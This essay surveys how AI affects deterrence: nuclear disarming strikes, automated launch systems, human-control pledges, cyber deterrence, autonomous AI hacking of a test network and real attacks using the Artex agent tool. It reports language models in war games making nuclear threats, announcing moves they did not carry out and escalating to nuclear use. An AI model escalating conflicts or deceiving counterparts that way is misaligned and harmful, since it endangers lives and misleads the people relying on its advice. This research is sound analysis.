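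AI may also help governments see what other countries are doing. Hickey notes that models can sift large amounts of evidence for signs of military activity, and Lonergan expects deterrence to benefit if governments can better judge each other's capabilities and intentions. She adds that the algorithms must be reliable and the data not too biased, which is hard to ensure when an adversary is trying to fool them. The analyst Edward Geist, whom she cites, calls AI a "fog of war machine" and expects it to make deception more effective.

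### Attack and defence without nuclear weapons

Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war once more than one country has it. Better sensors and more accurate weapons make exposed targets easier to hit, and an army has to expose itself to take ground. He worries more about a surprise attack. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. His remedy is to move and hide forces, as governments do to protect nuclear missiles.

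Fearon thinks AI-assisted hacking could be a mild force for peace if it makes both sides doubt their own networks. Commanders who suspect that hackers have got in can't be sure that a complicated operation will work, and when something breaks they can't tell an enemy attack from an ordinary fault, so starting a war looks riskier. But one side might become so much better at hacking that it could clear hackers out of its own networks and shut down its rival's. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

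He also expects delays, because even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and soldiers who have practised with it, and the people involved will disagree about thousands of small decisions. The biggest military gains may therefore go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, and he doubts that being first to invent something will matter as much.

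### Could AI take away a second strike?

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States cannot safely invade because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon compares ordinary wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. AI would restore the advantage of strength only if it removed the other side's secure second strike.

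AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in three ways. It could help an attacker find all of an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them at once. It could make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived. Or it could break into the nuclear command system, which is made up of the sensors, people and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligent AI to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

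Fearon does not think any of this would be reliable. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, lorry-mounted launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying them all would be about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, it would have to succeed against each target about 99.95 per cent of the time. To be reasonably confident of that success rate, it would need nearly 6,000 realistic trials without a failure.

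The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Fearon emphasizes testing. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces, and he does not see how AI could estimate the odds for an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps. The failures would probably not be independent. One software fault, or one wrong assumption about submarine noise, might leave dozens of targets intact.

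Defenders can also make the attacker's task harder, often cheaply, for example by putting out decoys. Geist argues that decoys may make combining the readings from so many sensors too hard for any computer. If AI let attackers find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

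Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and a country can send decoys along with them. It can also attack without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate government might smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

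A cyberattack would probably disrupt nuclear command only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored control. Governments already keep much of the system physically separate from outside networks, and Fearon recommends doing so more rigorously. Submarines still need to receive orders by radio, for which he suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. The printed codes may be more dependable than the encryption, because no computer, however capable, can break codes that are truly random, the same length as the message and never reused.

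This is a good argument against expecting a safe disarming strike, but it applies to some countries better than others. Fearon describes states that have prepared their forces well. A state with a few dozen warheads in known places has less room for error, and he concedes that the speed of any countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. Until those countermeasures are ready, an attack might be more likely to succeed than before, though never certain to. He also sets aside AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in a command system. He offers no defence against this, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main worry.

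### When governments fear a disarming strike anyway

Goldstein and Salib share many of Fearon's doubts. Nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, and even very good software can't recover the sound of a submarine if too little of it gets through the water. But they are unsure this is enough, and they mention the systems that transmit launch orders as a possible weakness. They are especially concerned about what governments would do if they believed their arsenals were about to become useless.

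Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so a country with AI-guided assassin drones might delay retaliation by killing the president. The United States could respond by letting more people give the order. Another government might build a "dead hand" that launches automatically, perhaps whenever a regular coded message fails to arrive. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile in place. Missile defence could not prevent this, and enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter wherever they happened.

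Goldstein and Salib warn that these measures would make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely. Some of Fearon's countermeasures have the same drawback. A bomb hidden in a foreign city may survive a first strike on its owner's bases, but the owner can hardly give it the guards and procedures that nuclear surety requires.

A frightened government might also attack first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel compelled to strike if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. In both cases, the government lacks assurance that restraint will keep it safe.

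Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, since few leaders would find the gains worth the gamble. He worries more about two governments frightening each other in a crisis. He proposes that a government make its own forces harder to destroy, which should help against both real and imagined dangers, as long as the government trusts its own precautions.

If nuclear deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the leading AI power to gain most in places where its rivals would not risk nuclear war. American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, and the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country far ahead in AI might win such conflicts more often and so start more of them, which would worsen the stability-instability paradox. Fearon also thinks AI could help countries seize marginal territory,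 but he does not see this as very new in military history.

### Automating the threat

A system resembling the dead hand has already been built and may still exist. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still had to take the last step.

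Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use automation to support aggression. An opponent may expect a leader who threatens nuclear war to back down, but a computer would carry out the threat unless someone had programmed it not to. Handing the decision to a computer therefore makes the threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back down, much as an army commits itself to fight by burning the bridge behind it, though the step is more drastic.

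Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

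Each member of the public read one version, while the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. For the second and third experiments, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing Putin's red line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
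|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public, but it did not change most people's minds. In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The MPs' response is harder to explain, because they became less willing to resist without finding the threat any more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved,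 or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment, automation raised the perceived risk of defying Putin by about 12 points and the perceived risk of an accidental attack if NATO held back by about 13. Because both risks rose by similar amounts, someone who compared only those two would have no more reason to hold back than before. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still persuade a target to give in. That makes sense if giving in would get the machine switched off, but Putin made no such promise in the scenario. Lonergan expects a similar problem with military AI in general. Autonomy and speed can make a threat more credible, but if nobody can stop the response in time, they also weaken the assurance that a target who complies won't be attacked.

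A real government would also have to convince its rivals that the system existed and was switched on, which the experiments took for granted. It could claim to have an automatic system while secretly keeping an override, and rivals would know this was possible. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a partly believable claim may work, since it raises the possibility that the government has given up some control.

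A false alarm in 1983 shows the danger of an error. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning to his superiors. An automated launch system might have had nobody to make that judgment. Software that learns from examples has a further weakness, because there is almost no data on nuclear war for it to learn from. Keeping an officer at the controls would help less if that officer trusted the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

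### The promise to keep humans in control

In a formal review of its nuclear policy in 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, McGuire had suggested such a pledge in the White House in 2021, and Defense Department officials found the idea strange. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

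In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the same sentence about this in its own account of the meeting. Vaddi, who had worked on the issue, counts this as a success but would not call it an agreement. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The statement includes no way to check what either side does, and both keep their military use of AI secret. The two governments discussed human control of military AI again in autumn 2026.

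It isn't clear how many nuclear powers have promised to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine, including Russia, as having promised human control "in some form". Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no pledge like those of the United States, China, Britain and France. The two sources may disagree because one reads government statements more loosely than the other, and a pledge that depends on a loose reading is hard to rely on in a crisis.

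The Chinese and American statement is also narrower than the American policy of 2022, which covers the actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out. A person can have sole authority to launch and still rely on an AI system's account of what is happening. McGuire favours using AI throughout early warning and detection, and thinks people who want to keep it out of nuclear command altogether have misunderstood the problem. In his view, only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Slovic and Lin (2026) are more worried about AI's influence on that decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

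### Language models in war games

Researchers have studied what such advice might look like by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated crises. The early studies are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as decision-makers for invented nations. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 later models in 2025.

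In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

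Both sides made nuclear threats or put nuclear forces on alert in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached a given level. "Tactical" weapons are for use against forces on the battlefield, while "strategic" strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
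| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated moves that were already extreme.

Nuclear threats did not work well as deterrents. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of the actual uses of tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing, and at most the models became less violent.

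A reputation for restraint did not bring safety either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four that it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but then forecast only a threat just before GPT-5.2 struck. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI will predict adversaries better. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

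Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint with a different design. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They repeated every prompt five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

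Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a chance of about 28 per cent over 16 turns. That is still far below the 64 per cent for GPT-5.2, which both studies tested, so the set-up probably matters too. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, while the models in the other study advised on one decision and did not face a response. Every game in Payne's study also produced a winner, even those that ended in nuclear strikes, which real leaders could not count on.

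Models' advice can also depend on which country they are advising and which language they reason in, which ought to worry anyone using it. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy, since the models often cited a country's own doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

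The models sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, who might also disagree with one another. But an officer who consulted a model only once could not tell that it might have given the opposite advice if asked again.

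## Can states deter attacks carried out with AI?

Most known attacks made with AI target computer networks. Governments were trying to deter hackers long before hackers could use AI, and that experience is the best available guide. The other main worry is that AI could help attackers with biological weapons, which could do much more harm and which governments have much less experience deterring.

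### The argument over cyber deterrence

Nye thinks the nuclear comparison has set the wrong standard for success. The United States wants to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats most hacking more like crime, which police and courts reduce but never end. By that standard, he argues, punishment, denial, entanglement and norms can together achieve a good deal, even though hackers sometimes get past all of them. A government also doesn't have to answer hacking with hacking. When Senator Angus King complained in 2015 that nobody would build a destroyer without guns, Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the United States could respond to a cyberattack by other means. A 2011 White House strategy had already reserved the right to use diplomatic, economic and military means.

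These other means also make better threats than cyber weapons do. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that a cyber weapon loses almost all its value once its owner reveals what it is. A government can announce sanctions or move a warship without making either less effective.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett (2017) argued in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that threats are poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. Deterrence is meant to keep each rival on its own side of a border by threatening a response if it crosses. Computer networks keep hackers in constant contact with their targets, so there is no period of calm for a threat to preserve. Fischerkeller (2017) summarized the argument in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, writing that unknown hackers had repeatedly gained an advantage by being aggressive, while countries that relied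 on deterrence lost ground. Many of the hackers' intrusions fell short of what lawyers would call an armed attack.

Fischerkeller and Harknett proposed "persistent engagement" instead. A government's hackers would work every day to disrupt the other side's hacking operations and keep the initiative, rather than wait for an attack serious enough to punish. According to press reports, US Cyber Command did this during the 2018 midterm elections, when it cut a Russian propaganda company off from the internet. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), Miller and Pollard called the idea a central element of American strategy.

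### What the record supports

Nye lists the main disruptive attacks up to 2016. The Shamoon virus destroyed about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. North Korea damaged Sony Pictures in 2014 over a film that mocked its leader. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours. He accepts that all of these could count as failures of deterrence, but the damage to national security was modest. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, had warned in 2012 that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country, but nobody had done so.

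Deterrence may help explain the absence of an attack, but that absence alone doesn't show how much deterrence contributed. Nye notes that destroying things through a network is harder than it looks in films, because attackers can't be sure how a complicated system will respond or how long the damage will last. A government at peace may also have no reason to black out another country's cities.

Threats have done much less to stop spying. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking companies and government agencies. CNN's *US charges Chinese hackers* (Lyngaas, 2025) reported that none was in American custody, and hackers who stay at home have little to fear from an indictment. That September, *Chinese hackers breach US software and law firms amid trade fight* (Lyngaas, 2025) described intruders who had stayed inside some American networks for over a year. The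 FBI has said that China's hackers outnumber all its own agents by at least 50 to 1. Italian police did arrest one suspect in July 2025, and the FBI called him one of the first hackers linked to Chinese intelligence it had ever captured.

Persistent engagement hasn't stopped the spying either. These intrusions came years after US Cyber Command adopted it. A critique published by HCSS, a Dutch research institute, warns that the strategy may provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive tools. A War on the Rocks review of a later book by Fischerkeller, Harknett and Emily Goldman praises their account of why states compete online without going to war, but finds their recommendations weaker.

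The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, a 2019 column in The Strategist, Nye wrote that persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by raising an adversary's costs. A later paper by Fischerkeller and colleagues, *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, gives deterrence a role alongside defence and persistence. The record fits this compromise fairly well. Threats probably help prevent rare, highly destructive attacks, which a victim would have strong reasons to answer, while spying and minor disruption continue despite them.

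### What AI can now do without help

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on attacks by AI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, human experts had spent five months building and securing the network and had not deliberately left any way in. AISI told each model only to take control of the company's research systems. The table combines figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

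| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model first completed an easier, weakly defended AISI network only in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

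The test was easier for the attacker than a real network would be. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, and some standard Windows protections were off. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

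The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would get twelve in a row about one time in twenty. Even that rate would worry most defenders when an attempt costs $168.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model succeeded 39 per cent of the time on Irregular's "hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

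### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attackers have mostly been doing something simpler. Many have used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer released for free in July 2026 so that organisations could test their own networks. The user sets a goal, and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves) do most of the work. The agents can run on models from several suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

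The FBI said in an advisory on 13 November that attackers were using a tool called Artex by August. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, the bureau found the tool let people with limited skills automate several stages of an intrusion. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

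On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in such attacks in Britain since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, including default passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. But the NCSC warned in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

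In Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a regulator, monthly reports stayed below 200 until June, then rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The regulator received 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. The figures are preliminary and exclude financial and telecommunications companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so the number of reports may have grown faster than the number of attacks. Japanese officials suspect AI in many of the cases, but the regulator's figures don't separate those from the rest.

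On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to carry out various stages of an intrusion with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Much like the NCSC, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had concluded that attackers were using familiar methods faster and against more targets. Google, however, found 22 attacks on previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*.

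None of these figures can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as better reporting. But agencies in three countries saw attacks increase in the same few months, just after free tools for automating attacks appeared, so AI is the most likely explanation.

### When the evidence points to a tool

That autumn hackers also broke into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture. Early suspicion fell on China partly because the intruders had used Artex, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. Artex is Chinese-made, but its use is weak evidence of China's involvement because anyone could download it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of its control panel exposed on the internet.

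American specialists later considered the hours the intruders worked and the networks they chose, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *New York Times* reporting. Officials grew more confident that the hackers had links to China, though their agencies have not confirmed this publicly and China denies it. Working hours may become a less useful clue as hackers hand more of the job to AI agents, which can run all night. Investigators have also relied on habits, such as the way a group writes its code. There will be fewer habits to recognise if many groups use the same few tools and let models write their code.

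Blaming the wrong attacker could be dangerous. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million customers' addresses from JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A third party might also stage an attack to draw two governments into a conflict.

Still, attribution doesn't have to be perfect to deter. Nye separates three audiences for the evidence, which are the victim's government, the attacker and the public. The government can combine network records with informants and intercepted messages. The attacker knows what it did, but can't be sure what the victim has found out. The public may want proof, but supplying it can expose how the government got it. After North Korea attacked Sony, many technical experts doubted the official account until a leak suggested that the United States had access to North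 Korean networks, which presumably made that access less useful. Britain's experience is fairly encouraging. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had traced most of the nationally significant incidents to hostile governments.

A government may also identify the attacker and do very little. When Donald Trump was asked about the suspected Chinese breaches, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Most governments spy, so they find it awkward to punish others for spying, and potential attackers know this.

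### What happens to the attacker's calculation

As introduced earlier, deterrence works when s × G < C + a × c × P. Suppose an attacker uses AI to attack a network, and the chance of identifying the attacker (a) falls from the nuclear example's 0.95 to 0.2, while the chance that the defender then carries out the threat (c) falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The other values stay the same. The attacker expects to gain 0.5 × 100 = 50 and lose 5 + (0.2 × 0.3 × 200) = 17, so it attacks.

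Punishment contributes only 12 to the expected loss, because the attacker probably won't be identified and, if it is, probably won't be punished. Promising to be tougher isn't enough, because even if the defender were certain to retaliate against every attacker it identified, the expected loss would be 45, still less than the expected gain of 50. With c at 0.3, the chance of identification would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.75. Better defences work without anyone learning who the attacker is. If they cut the chance of success to 0.15, the expected gain falls to 15, less than the expected loss of 17, and the attacker stays away.

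The numbers are invented, and this result is fragile. Small changes reverse it:

| Situation | Values changed from the first row | Expected gain | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a network with AI | – | 50 | 17 | Attack |
| Better defences | s = 0.15 | 15 | 17 | Deterred |
| Better defences, cheaper attack | s = 0.15, C = 1 | 15 | 13 | Attack |
| Better defences, more valuable target | s = 0.15, G = 200 | 30 | 17 | Attack |
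| Better defences, no punishment | s = 0.15, P = 0 | 15 | 5 | Attack |
| Attack so serious that the victim must respond | a = 0.8, c = 0.8 | 50 | 133 | Deterred |

Deterrence in the second row relies mostly on denial, but still needs some help from punishment. In the last row, punishment is enough without better defences, because a government whose capital had lost electricity would use every means it had to find out who was responsible, and would find it hard not to respond.

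AI also makes deterrence harder by lowering the cost of attacking many targets. Suppose an attacker tries to break into ten well-defended organisations (s = 0.15) and would be punished only once, however many it breaks into. It expects to gain 10 × 15 = 150 and to lose (10 × 5) + 12 = 62. To deter it, the defenders would have to reduce its chance of success at each organisation to below about 0.06, compared with 0.17 for a single target. If automation cut the cost of each attempt from 5 to 0.5, they would have to reduce it to below about 0.02. Attacking ten organisations would leave more clues, but even if the attacker were sure to be identified, its expected loss at the original cost of 5 per attempt would rise only to 110, still less than its expected gain of 150.

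AI makes denial more important than punishment for everyday attacks, but it also makes denial harder. Defenders can respond by making each attempt more expensive as well as less likely to succeed. For example, the NCSC suggests planting decoys that use up an agent's time and budget. This helps less when someone other than the attacker is paying for the agent. Amazon's decoy systems recorded attackers searching for access keys belonging to customers of commercial AI services, and using stolen keys to pay for more searches.

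### States, criminals and terrorists

A large state has territory, armed forces and trade that a victim can threaten without a cyberattack. Nye (2016), in *Can China be Deterred in Cyber Space?*, therefore thinks it may be easier to deter China from an act of force than to deter smaller groups from lesser harm. AI doesn't make a state's ports or factories any less vulnerable. A major attack would also usually follow a quarrel that suggested who was behind it.

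This reassurance has two weak points. First, once a war has begun, the attacker is already suffering much of the punishment. American officials accuse China of entering military transport networks so that it could sabotage an American response to an invasion of Taiwan. If China had already decided to fight the United States, the threat of sanctions would be unlikely to prevent that sabotage. Second, some governments have less to lose. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said he was less worried about China wrecking American infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states". With AI, such states could attempt things that used to require a large and skilled intelligence service.

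The threat of prison or of losing their profits can deter criminals, who mostly want money, but many live in countries whose police leave them alone. Some work for governments. Eight of the Chinese nationals charged in 2025 allegedly worked for I-Soon, a company with contracts from China's police, intelligence service and military. Threatening the government that employs or shelters such criminals may achieve more than threatening the criminals themselves.

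Denial works well against criminals because they can choose among victims. A company that is harder to rob than its neighbours will lose less, though the criminals may rob the neighbours instead. Nye argues in a 2019 column, reprinted by Annabaa (2019), that denial matters more against non-state actors than against major states, whose intelligence agencies will get through most defences with enough time and effort. AI may narrow that difference. Only a few organisations could once afford a patient, skilled team, but an agent that tries one approach after another for 15 hours at a cost of $168 is a partial substitute.

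Terrorists are often the hardest to threaten. A group that wants attention may claim responsibility for an attack, so better attribution doesn't help the defender, and threats of punishment have little effect on a person who is ready to die. Groups that hold territory or depend on a sponsor are more exposed, because a government can threaten the territory or the sponsor. Against the rest, governments have to rely on making attacks fail and on keeping terrorists from getting the means of mass killing.

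### Mass killing by small groups

Fearon doubts that AI will let one great power disarm another, but in the Perry World House collection he is much more worried about individuals and small groups. He expects advanced AI to make biological and chemical weapons, and possibly radiological ones, easier to develop. If AI allowed people everywhere to make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, he thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

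Deterrence fails here because the world's population is so large. If only one person in ten million wanted to start an epidemic and could do so with AI, that would be 800 people. If the threat of punishment discouraged 99 per cent of them, eight would be left. Nye's comparison with crime is reasonable for data theft, because a country can live with some of it, but it doesn't hold for an attack that must not happen even once.

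Fearon is somewhat less worried about governments using biological weapons, because they would risk retaliation in kind or worse and would need some way to stop their own populations from falling ill. He considers whether AI could design a pathogen that harmed only chosen groups, but suspects that human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would make this hard.

Fearon's fear about small groups is a forecast, and there are reasons to hope it is wrong. Knowing how to make a weapon has never been enough, because a group must also produce and deliver it on a large scale, which is difficult and harder to hide from the authorities. An agent that spread from person to person would remove some of that protection, but Fearon cites a review that found experts divided over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. AI might also help develop vaccines and treatments.

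He sees some chance of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China may have a similar interest in restricting AI-assisted work on biological and chemical weapons. But scientists would benefit greatly from wide access to the same capabilities, and inspectors would struggle to identify forbidden work. This kind of nonproliferation is therefore harder than the nuclear kind, but still more promising than threatening every potential attacker.

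### Can suppliers be held responsible?

When the attacker is anonymous or has nothing to lose, governments may do better to pressure whoever supplied the AI. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has offices, assets and a reputation, so it will respond to fines and lawsuits. It can also see how customers use models that run on its own computers.

Suppliers already do some policing. Anthropic found that 67.3 per cent of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When early tests of Astra could not rule this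 out, the company increased testing of its safeguards. Suppliers' records could also improve attribution, because a company may be able to link an attack to an account and a payment even when the victim sees only Artex.

Blaming a supplier for every attack made with its model would be unfair. A request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from an attacker or from the network's owner, and an attacker with a stolen access key looks like a paying customer. A fairer rule would hold the supplier responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as checking who gets access to its most dangerous capabilities and acting on signs of misuse. As with accidents, a regulator could enforce these precautions before any harm was done.

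The rule would not reach models whose developers publish the weights, because users can run those on their own machines and remove the safeguards. The NCSC says attackers often rely on such models or on illegal resellers of commercial ones, and it has seen Russian hackers retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In 2025 open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's internal tests of cyber skills, and the gap was smaller in later tests. AISI expects that during 2027 open models may match the abilities seen in Zero Energy. Controls on commercial suppliers may therefore give defenders only months of extra time.

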